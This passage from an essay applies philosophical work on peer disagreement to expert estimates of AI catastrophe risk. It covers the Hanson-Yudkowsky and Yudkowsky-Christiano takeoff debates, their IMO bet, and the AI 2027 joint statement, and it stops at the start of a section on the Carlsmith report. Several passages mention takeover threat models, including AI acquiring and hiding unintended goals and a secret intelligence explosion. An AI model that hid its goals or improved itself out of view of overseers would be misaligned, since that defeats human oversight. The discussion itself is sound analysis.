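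Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should give the verdicts of someone they consider an equally good judge the same weight as their own, a position known as the equal weight view. Suppose two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of close horse races without learning the results, and one of them is 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she will think that she was right about 70 times and her friend about 30. She will conclude that she is the better judge without having checked a single result, which Elga calls absurd.

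These arguments depend on a rule that Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls Independence. Under this rule, people deciding how far to trust someone who disagrees with them about a claim must set aside the reasoning behind their own view of that claim. Otherwise the first friend could argue that the answer is $43, so the second friend must have made a mistake this time. An amateur could dismiss any number of experts in the same way.

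Independence still lets people dismiss some answers. If the second friend had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, the first could safely ignore her. Christensen argues that comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't done it. Elga handles a similar case by asking what the first friend would have expected beforehand. He would have expected that if her answer struck him as insane, he was probably right. But if she found his answer just as insane, and each had been right in half of their past disagreements of this kind, they would again be equally likely to be right.

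People on both sides of the AI debate find the other side's figures absurd. By Elga's rule, neither side should treat that reaction as a reason to favor its own figures unless its past reactions of this kind have proved right more often than the other side's, and nobody can have such a record on human extinction.

### Whether good reasoning should still count

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. One says 0.2, and the other badly overrates the evidence and says 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, and they would have ended up there whatever the evidence was, as long as they started at 0.2 and 0.8. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 0.3 but the peers say 0.7 and 0.9. They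 settle on 0.8, which the equal weight view seems to make reasonable, though neither had a good reason for such a high figure.

Kelly thinks that even someone who reasons well should take other people's opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently decides that it is unsound. She would be unreasonable to remain practically certain, even though she is right. If the whole profession can lower her confidence, the first colleague must have lowered it a little. On Kelly's "total evidence view", her belief should depend on both the original evidence and how her peers responded to it. The balance varies from case to case, and many independent opinions can outweigh almost everything else.

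Christensen replies that conciliation is a response to only one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion. The peers who settled on 0.8 still have a reason to correct their original mistake, so conciliation doesn't make their credence rational. He accepts that the person who correctly said 0.2 should move to 0.5, because responding properly to misleading evidence isn't irrational.

Kelly's view suits the AI debate in one way, because people who have exchanged arguments can, as Kelly notes, examine the reasoning behind each other's estimates. When two thermometers disagree, their owners usually can't see why. A researcher who finds a bad step in a colleague's argument has more evidence than the colleague's percentage alone.

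Kelly's view is less useful to a researcher deciding whether to move, since people who misread evidence usually think they have read it correctly. Kelly answers that someone who recognizes what the evidence supports has a better justification for thinking so than someone who is mistaken, even if both feel equally sure. This is plausible for a proof, which a mathematician can check line by line, but harder to accept for a forecast built from analogies and incomplete arguments.

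Kelly's point about numbers applies only when people reach their opinions independently. Many AI researchers have read the same books and essays and learned about the risks from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent thinkers.

The conciliatory view also faces a problem when applied to itself, because philosophers disagree about it. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that anyone who believed the equal weight view would have to become less confident in it, because some of their peers reject it. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, philosophers have responded largely negatively to the conciliatory view. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that this disagreement had made him significantly less confident in the view, but that he suspected he was still a bit more confident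 than his own view allowed.

### Whether both estimates can be reasonable

These arguments mostly rely on the assumption that one credence best fits the evidence, but permissivists hold that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one. For example, paleontologists who have read the same papers still disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call all but one side irrational.

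The philosopher Roger White made the best-known objection to permissivism, the view that people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose that someone's evidence makes it equally rational to believe a claim and to disbelieve it. She could study the evidence, or she could randomly take one of two pills, one that would make her believe the claim and one that would make her disbelieve it. She would end up with a rational opinion either way, so a permissivist seems to have no reason to think that studying the evidence is a better way to reach the truth, though it obviously is.

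In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) argues that people have different epistemic standards, or ways of getting from evidence to beliefs. A Bayesian's standards are her priors, including her views about what each piece of evidence would mean. Part of having a standard is thinking that it tends to lead to the truth. Someone therefore has good reason to refuse a pill that would give her a belief that conflicts with her standards, or replace them with standards she currently considers less reliable. She can't defend her standards without relying on them, but neither can someone who thinks that only one set of standards is rational.

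Schoenfield concludes that people should lose confidence when they have independent grounds to suspect that they have been irrational. If two friends work out a restaurant bill and get different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake, so both should lose confidence. When people disagree because they use different but equally rational standards, their disagreement doesn't show that either has made a mistake, and both can keep their beliefs.

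Christensen describes a case that makes it hard to accept that an expert can keep an estimate while admitting that the evidence supports a peer's equally well. Two doctors agree about all the facts of a patient's illness, but one gives more weight to a theory's simplicity and is 65% confident in diagnosis A, while the other gives more weight to its fit with the data and is 65% confident in diagnosis B. The treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order it while admitting that the evidence supports the second doctor's estimate just as well. A government deciding whether to slow down AI development is in a similar position, because it has to act on one estimate or another.

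Philosophers have not settled this dispute. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that Schoenfield's answer fails but keeps a different form of her general strategy. Tokhadze (2022), in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, gives a new argument for White's side. Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the dispute is almost entirely about words.

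Permissivism fits *ai might kill everyone*, which stays at a few percent without treating Manley's 30% as crazy. It doesn't help LeCun, who called Amodei "deluded", because Schoenfield lets people keep their beliefs only if they accept that the alternative is just as rational. The size of the gap matters too. Few people would deny that 10% and 12% could both be reasonable, but it takes a much stronger form of permissivism to defend both 20% and 0.12%, whose odds differ by a factor of about 208.

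### Who counts as a peer

Before applying any of these views, people have to decide who their peers are. Under Elga's test, a person counts someone else as a peer on a question if they think the two of them would be equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed about it. This test is easy enough to apply to arithmetic, where friends can look back at past sums.

Deciding whether to move toward someone who disagrees is harder when the question is connected to many others. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, even when she sets aside her own reasoning about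 abortion itself. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed she thinks Beth is, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to treat their opinions equally.

Disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe usually comes with disagreement about other claims. People who expect a catastrophe tend to think that AI will soon far exceed human abilities, that training can give it goals nobody intended, and that it could hide those goals. People who don't expect one usually reject at least one of these claims. Each side can therefore use its views on these claims to predict that the other will be wrong about catastrophe, without relying on its own conclusion about catastrophe.

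This makes it very easy to dismiss opponents. Elga considers the objection that people would listen only to those who already agree with them. He replies that they should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. He adds that they will also meet near-peers who disagree with them about a few related issues, and that they should move a fair way toward those people's views.

A stronger objection is that Ann should treat all the related issues as one question and set aside all her reasoning about it. Elga answers that she would then have no opinion left about how reliable Beth is. Ann might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they also disagree about whether that makes someone good at ethics.

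The same problem comes up between superforecasters, who have good short-term records, and AI safety researchers, who have spent much longer thinking about AI. Which qualification is better depends partly on whether advanced AI will behave like earlier technologies, which is one of the things they disagree about. Each group can blame the other's method, and neither has a record on the question itself. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to the work of the philosopher Jonathan Matheson makes a similar point about everyday disagreements, where it is often unclear whether two people are peers or which is better placed to judge. Matheson holds an equal weight view and accepts its skeptical consequences.

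Elga's answer works less well when opponents have a lot in common. He says that if Ann and Beth agreed on most political questions, they might well be peers, or nearly so, and would have to give each other's views significant weight. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award for work on the same kind of AI. They have enough common ground to assess each other's judgment, so Elga's version of the equal weight view probably requires both to move toward each other.

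Experts who counted only their allies as peers would treat agreement within their camp as confirmation and disagreement from outside as a sign of incompetence. They could easily end up like Kelly's two peers who talked each other into 0.8.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Outside academic philosophy, people in the AI debate have argued about whether to defer to experts at all. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky criticizes what he calls "modest epistemology", the habit of assuming that one can't do better than experts or other people like oneself. His main example is the Bank of Japan. Although he isn't an economist, he had come to think the bank was creating too little money, at enormous cost to the country. The bank changed its policy in 2013, and Yudkowsky thinks the results supported the critics he had believed.

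Yudkowsky recommends deciding how much to defer to experts by asking whether the people in charge would have noticed and fixed an error. He doesn't claim that amateurs usually know better. He wouldn't try to outguess the price of a well-known stock, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. The officials who ran the Bank of Japan had no comparable reward for getting their policy right, so he saw less reason to defer to them.

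He also asks whom a modest person should defer to. Most people are religious, and many are highly intelligent, but few atheists who favor modesty move far toward theism. If they reply that religious people are not their peers on this question, they are relying on their own judgment after all.

Gregory Lewis defended modesty the same year in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He distinguished between what a person would believe from their own analysis alone and what they should believe after taking everyone else's views into account. A researcher could tell colleagues that her own estimate is 30% but make decisions as if the risk were 8%. This answers the worry that nobody would contribute anything new if everyone deferred. Published estimates of P(doom) would also be easier to interpret if people said which of the two figures they were giving, which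 they rarely do.

Yudkowsky's examples can't show how often contrarians are right, because that would require counting their failures too. Many amateurs have been sure that a central bank was making a terrible mistake. Still, he is right that deferring to experts takes judgment. Someone who wants to defer on AI risk has to choose among machine learning researchers, safety specialists and superforecasters, who give different answers.

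His test about incentives doesn't settle the matter either. AI companies profit from continued development, and some of their critics have built careers on warning about it. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would die out, so experts have no equivalent of a stock price to defer to.

### Two ways to meet in the middle

Suppose two experts decide to split the difference. One puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%, figures that come from the two sides of an eight-week collaboration in 2023. The plain average is about 10%. The experts could also take the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, so the result is about 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

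| Rule | Result | Change in the first expert's odds | Change in the second expert's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.06% | Divided by 2.2 | Multiplied by 93 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | Divided by 14.4 | Multiplied by 14.4 |

Experts can therefore "meet in the middle" in more than one way. If they take the plain average, both move by the same number of percentage points, but the second expert has to update as if on very strong evidence. If they take the geometric mean, both update as if on evidence of the same strength.

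Philosophers who talk about splitting the difference usually mean taking the plain average. In Kelly's example, an agnostic at 0.5 and an atheist at 0.1 meet at 0.3. But Elga says his view doesn't require simple averaging, and Christensen thinks averaging is sometimes clearly wrong. Someone at 92% who learns that a peer reached 91% may have reason to go above 92%.

The plain average makes sense if exactly one of the two experts has understood the problem and an onlooker has no idea which. The right figure is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, which averages to 10.06%. If both experts divide their totals among several kinds of catastrophe, an onlooker can also average the estimates for each kind, add up the results, and get the same total. This doesn't generally work with the geometric mean.

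Another advantage of the geometric mean is that experts get the same answer whether they update on new evidence before or after combining their estimates. Suppose they agree that some event is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and the event then happens. The geometric mean gives 8.0% in either order, while the plain average gives 28% if they update first and 36% if they average first. The 28% figure is lower because it still weights the experts equally, although the first expert thought the event more likely and so should now count for more.

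But one very low estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean. If the second expert had said one in 10 million, the plain average would still have been 10%, while the geometric mean would have been about 0.016%. The lower figure is appropriate if the expert has strong evidence for such a low number, but not if "one in 10 million" just meant "very unlikely".

There is some evidence that using odds to combine forecasts makes them more accurate. Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, used predictions from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. They averaged the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, and then moved the result further from 50%. This beat several widely used methods. The researchers could check the answers to those questions, and it is unclear whether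 the same method would work for forecasts of extinction.

### How far people actually move

Psychologists have measured how far people move toward someone else's estimate. In a typical experiment, participants estimate something like the date of a historical event, see another person's estimate and then give a final answer. A participant who moves from 1800 to 1830 after seeing an estimate of 1900 has given that estimate a weight of 30%.

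In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions, and called this egocentric discounting. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate. *A Meta-analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2022) put the average weight given to advice at 39%.

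Moving somewhat less than halfway toward a peer's estimate can still give most of the gain in accuracy. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, moving halfway reduces the average squared error by 50%, moving 39% of the way reduces it by 48%, and moving 30% of the way reduces it by 42%. Yaniv found that advice made people more accurate, though less so than it could have.

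The loss in accuracy is larger if some of the people included in the average don't move at all. If six people in ten go halfway and the other four ignore the advice, the average weight on it is still 30%, but the squared error falls by only 30%. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people often chose one of the two estimates instead of combining them, and that most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

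Yaniv found that people discounted advice most when they knew a lot about the subject and the advice was far from their own estimate, as is often the case when AI experts disagree. Discounting distant advice can be reasonable, since someone who dates the French Revolution to 1500 probably knows little history. But with AI risk, nobody can look up the answer to find out whose estimate is far off.

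It is also difficult to measure how far an expert has moved, because the result depends on the scale. If the expert at 0.12% gave the estimate of the one at 20% a weight of 30%, the new estimate would be about 6% if the percentages were averaged, but only about 0.6% if the log odds were.

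## Three public exchanges between named researchers

People in the advice experiments usually see a stranger's estimate with no reasons attached, but in three public exchanges between 2008 and 2025, researchers who disagreed about AI already knew each other's views, explained their own at length and answered objections. All three exchanges were largely about whether AI would overtake human abilities abruptly or change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. The speed matters to many estimates of risk because people are more likely to catch and fix a dangerous fault if they have years to do it.

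### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve its own system so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a possibility now nicknamed "foom". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Each technology would help with the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad.

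Hanson reasoned from economic theory and the history of growth, in which useful inventions come from many places and competitors soon copy them. Yudkowsky started from an account of what intelligence is and how it affects the world. A steam engine can't design a better steam engine, but an AI that redesigned itself would also become a better designer. They therefore disagreed about which facts were relevant before they disagreed about any forecast. Past growth is the best guide to AI if AI is one more powerful technology, but it may be little help if AI is a new kind of cause.

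Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew Aumann's theorem, and Hanson had already written about it with Cowen. By the standard Hanson proposed in 2006, each could keep his own prior only if he had reason to think it came from a better source than the other's. Hanson could cite the record of his methods in economics, and Yudkowsky could cite his closer look at the mechanism. But they disagreed about those methods, so neither could expect his reason to persuade the other.

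Yudkowsky gave his own explanation of the failure in September 2021, in a conversation that he and Christiano published as a transcript. He said that he rejected arguments like Hanson's because of generalizations from experience that he did not know how to convey, and that even long essays had not stopped readers from accepting such arguments. He also thought that abstract arguments persuade people partly because they sound like research papers, while his own concrete examples are easier to object to. If he was right about why he rejected the arguments, some of his evidence was evidence he could not share.

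In the same conversation, Yudkowsky claimed that events had refuted Hanson. He cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players; AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thought all three were more sudden or more general than Hanson's view allowed. He added that the years from 2015 to 2020 had favored his side even more than he had predicted, "which sure is a case of me being wrong".

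This verdict is hard to check. Christiano, who also knew the debate well, said that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him and that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. One commenter on the transcript pointed out that Christiano had found poor predictions on both sides of the 2008 debate, and that nobody could score any of them. Rob Bensinger, who defended Yudkowsky in the same thread, agreed that more explicit probabilities at the time would have been useful. Without them, each side can find support for its view in the same 13 years.

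### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Christiano took the gradual side when the argument resumed. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had just had a long conversation with Yudkowsky, had asked him to respond to *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky typed out his objections as he read, and then he and Christiano argued in a chat channel until after midnight.

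The essay defines "gradual" in a way that can be tested. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% to 4% he gave as typical at the time. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% until AI killed everyone.

Christiano's gradual takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If successive doublings take 12 months, six months, three months and so on, any number of them will fit into two years. He differed from Yudkowsky in expecting people to see the upheaval coming, because AI would already be earning trillions of dollars and disrupting many industries.

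His main argument was that a slightly worse version of any powerful technology usually comes first. Before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. If the mediocre one is worth a lot of money, somebody will already have built it, and the next version will be a modest improvement.

Yudkowsky answered that small changes in a design can have enormous effects, and gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron can trigger a reaction that releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a burst of neutrons will shrink by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 rounds, but if the average is 1.001, it will grow by about the same factor. He also compared humans with chimpanzees, which he said have at least 95% of the same brain design but nothing close to 10% of the impact on the world.

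Christiano had anticipated the point about chimpanzees in his essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build things, so that ability could appear suddenly. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this showed only that AI might develop differently from human intelligence, not that it would take the particular smooth path Christiano described.

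This disagreement reflected a broader one about how institutions, markets and inventions work. Christiano's argument works best if investors notice every promising route to powerful AI and pay for its early stages. Yudkowsky thought this assumed a far more competent world than the real one, the same mistake he had criticized in *Inadequate Equilibria*. In such a world, he said, factories would have been ready to make vaccines on the first day of the Covid pandemic. Rather like Elga's Ann and Beth, each man could expect the other to be wrong about takeoff because he thought the other was wrong about these broader questions.

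Agreement about takeoff speed would not have produced agreement about risk either. Yudkowsky was willing to discuss a world in which AI arrived through many small, well-funded steps, but he thought everyone would die in that world too. Takeoff speed was not a crux for him, because the answer would not have changed his credence in catastrophe.

### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky had said repeatedly that events surprised people who thought like Christiano. Christiano found this frustrating and asked him to make predictions in advance, so that neither of them could fit the facts to his own view afterward. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. Christiano said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts proved about as good as his own where they disagreed.

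Christiano and Yudkowsky found it surprisingly hard to find a checkable prediction they disagreed about. They considered Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had released that summer. Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers adopted it everywhere within two. He suggested betting against Christiano's forecast. Christiano doubted that this would work, because only a big jump in value would count against his view, and stagnation would surprise him no more than it would surprise Yudkowsky.

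Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its large profit margins and fall behind other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no competing forecast, so Nvidia's later boom did not count in his favor. They also discussed machine translation, romantic chatbots and self-driving cars, but did not find opposing forecasts on those topics either.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would look like Christiano's view coming true. But Yudkowsky could not win a bet on it until the world was ending. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) later put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He proposed that Yudkowsky win once the end of the world looked too close for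 those four years to happen, and admitted that this was unsatisfying.

Some of the difficulty came from misunderstanding. Yudkowsky listed events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much, and he expected the $10 trillion model only after humanity had faced the main danger from AI.

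The larger obstacle was that Yudkowsky and Christiano expected much the same near future. Yudkowsky pointed out that they would both forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. Christiano said the September conversation had mainly changed his understanding of what Yudkowsky believed. He had assumed that someone who expected an AI to end the world out of nowhere would also expect AI products to start earning fortunes out of nowhere. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep the products off the market. This removed most of the testable differences between them. Observers can't learn who is right from an event to which both men gave the same probability, even if the two disagree enormously about what comes later.

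Yudkowsky kept an informal score. In October 2021 he described one result as an "iota of evidence" for Christiano, according to a later transcript from Christiano and Yudkowsky. Two weeks later he said that EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from unusually little play, flatly contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI if the result was true. Yudkowsky judged both results after the fact, so neither gave onlookers the kind of evidence that a prediction would have.

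### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 they finally found a question on which they differed, which was whether an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest for the world's best high school mathematicians.

Christiano at first put the chance of success in 2024 at about 1%. A forecasting site then put the chance of success by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%", though he admitted that he hadn't looked into the matter. He also said that hearing Christiano's 1% had probably moved his overall view a little, but that they ought to compare the estimates they had reached on their own. Lewis had drawn the same distinction between independent estimates and overall views in his defense of modesty, and here it kept the gap between the two men's estimates from narrowing before they bet.

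Christiano then looked up past problems and medal cutoffs. He raised his estimate for 2025 from below 4% to 8% for a gold medal, with 4% for solving the hardest problem. He attributed the change to the old exam papers, which he could have read without talking to anyone. Someone who saw only the numbers might instead conclude that he had moved about a third of the way toward Yudkowsky, close to the average weight people give advice.

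He published the bet in February 2022 and treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. They bet credibility rather than money. An observer who began with equal confidence in the two views could update on the result as follows.

| Result | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Factor | Observer's new credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 in favor of Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky 67%, Christiano 33% |
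| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 1.1 in favor of Christiano | Yudkowsky 48%, Christiano 52% |

Yudkowsky could gain much more than Christiano because both thought gold unlikely, and an unlikely event is more informative when it happens. Even so, a factor of two is weak evidence. An observer who was 80% confident in Christiano's view would fall only to 67% after one such result and to 20% after four independent ones. Christiano wrote that such updates are slow and that a larger collection of bets would have been better.

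One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had worked on the question for long, so the outcome tested a few hours of guesswork as much as two theories of AI. Christiano largely agreed with the commenter and moved his remark about the doubling into a footnote. He had already described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

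He also said in advance how a gold medal would change his other estimates. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change would roughly double the odds he gave. He said he would update less if AI won gold in only some years and never solved the hardest problems.

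### What happened in July 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not entered but had tested its model on the same problems. Each system solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest, and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that prediction markets and forecasters in a large 2022 tournament had thought a gold medal in 2025 unlikely.

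Christiano had stated his conditions for conceding before the contest, in a comment on the betting page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to exist before the contest, keep to the time limit of four and a half hours a day, and win gold without counting any partial credit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. After the results came out, a commenter on his original post reported that the market had paid out and that Christiano had confirmed the outcome.

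In the same comment, Christiano said that progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He partly blamed his very low first guesses on a tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in one's own field are for machines. He also noted that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the topic on which they disagreed most, so the bet was likely to test one of Christiano's weaker forecasts. This selection is a good reason not to judge all his forecasts by this one.

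The details also fit Christiano's expectations better than the result alone does. He had thought that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The problem that both systems failed was of this kind. But he had mainly worried that a specialized theorem-proving program would win gold in a year with a low cutoff. Instead, two language models won gold in a year when they needed five complete solutions.

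People who followed the contest disagreed about what it showed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that all five problems the AI systems solved were much easier than the hardest one Google's specialized AlphaProof system had solved in 2024. The third problem was also unusually easy for its position, and more than 15% of the human contestants solved it. With a more typical third problem, the systems might have missed gold, although the cutoff might also have been lower. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats the result as a big deal because general-purpose models wrote long proofs without outside tools.

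These readings contradict each other, but each is compatible with the bet. Yudkowsky and Christiano had been able to agree on how much a gold medal would count because they ignored how the AI would win it. Observers might have learned more about how AI would develop from a question about general-purpose language models, but the two men would have had to produce new probabilities for it.

### The joint statement of 2025

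New participants took up the dispute over speed in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described a future in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

In July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. Over two days they looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a list of things both camps agreed on, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

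Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI". They use it for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. The table combines their 11 points and lists the remaining disputes beside them.

| Subject | What both camps accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that works mostly as a tool and spreads gradually. | How long this period will last |
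| Strong AGI within ten years | It would not be a normal technology. | Whether it is likely. The *AI 2027* camp thinks so. The other camp thinks that building it requires slow feedback from the real world. |
| Benchmarks, or standard tests of AI | AI may beat human experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028. | How much this reveals about real work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. |
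| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029. | Whether developers will fix such faults within about ten years or need much longer |
| Overall importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet. | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI without it |
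| Critical systems | Current AI should not run them on its own. | Whether later systems could, after rigorous proof that they are safe |
| Policy | Companies should be open about safety and accept outside audits, governments need more expertise, and the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. | No dispute recorded |
| A secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it. | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion or run into outside limits |

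The main dispute is about what limits AI progress. *AI 2027* treats the systems' own ability as the main limit, so it predicts that progress will speed up sharply once AI can do AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits are outside the laboratory, including the time it takes to collect experience, gain trust and change how organizations work, and that better designs can't remove them. Hanson's 2008 view is similar in this respect, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue more from how people adopt technology than from the history of growth.

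Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up confusion about their essay. One section covers why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, and another covers the difficulty of understanding one worldview while committed to a different one. This suggests that a compromise between the two forecasts would not make sense to either camp. A forecast halfway between a rapid explosion and decades of slow adoption would need its own account of what holds AI back, and might be less plausible than either.

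Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum discussion, Narayanan also gave an earlier test, saying he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026.

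*AI 2027* offers no matching test in the joint statement. It does treat some benchmarks of AI research and software work as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development, so slow progress on real research tasks should count against its forecast. A reader asked about a harder case, in which AI handles 60% or 70% of research tasks by 2027 but people still supply the creative ideas. Both camps could claim that outcome as support unless they agree beforehand on how much research would speed up. They said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures early.

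Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast proved wrong within about a year, at least in mathematics, where AI systems produced hundreds of results in roughly a month in 2026. Agreement between camps that differ about the distant future is therefore not enough reason to trust a forecast about the near future.

### How far anyone moved

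The discussions changed what the participants believed about each other more than what they believed about AI. Christiano learned why Yudkowsky did not expect sudden profits before a sudden catastrophe, and the two camps in the 2025 exchange learned that they expected similar things for the next few years. Hanson and Yudkowsky found the source of their disagreement in 2008 but had no shared forecast that could later be used to test it.

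The largest recorded changes in forecasts had causes other than these exchanges. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, pushed back their median dates for strong AGI. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. This brought them a little closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but Kapoor and colleagues attribute the changes to events and to improvements in the forecasting model. By late 2026, Christiano was warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, and he also pointed to recent events.

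No one measured how likely the participants thought catastrophe was before and after these exchanges, so small shifts could have gone unnoticed. Large shifts seem unlikely, because Yudkowsky expected everyone to die even in the gradual scenario, and the camps in the 2025 exchange wrote that they still disagreed "wildly" about the long-term future.

These cases probably make experts look more stubborn than they are. All the participants were prominent and chose to argue in public, and most were already known for the position they defended. Experts who change their minds in private usually leave no public record, and those who have come to agree rarely debate each other in public. A fairer test would be to ask a wider group of informed people to read the same argument and give their own probabilities for each step.

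## One argument, many reviewers: the Carlsmith report

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits the case for catastrophe into six premises and gives a probability for each, so that readers can see exactly where they disagree. Joe Carlsmith wrote the report as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy then asked people with varied backgrounds to read it and give their own probabilities. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to above 77%.

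### The six premises

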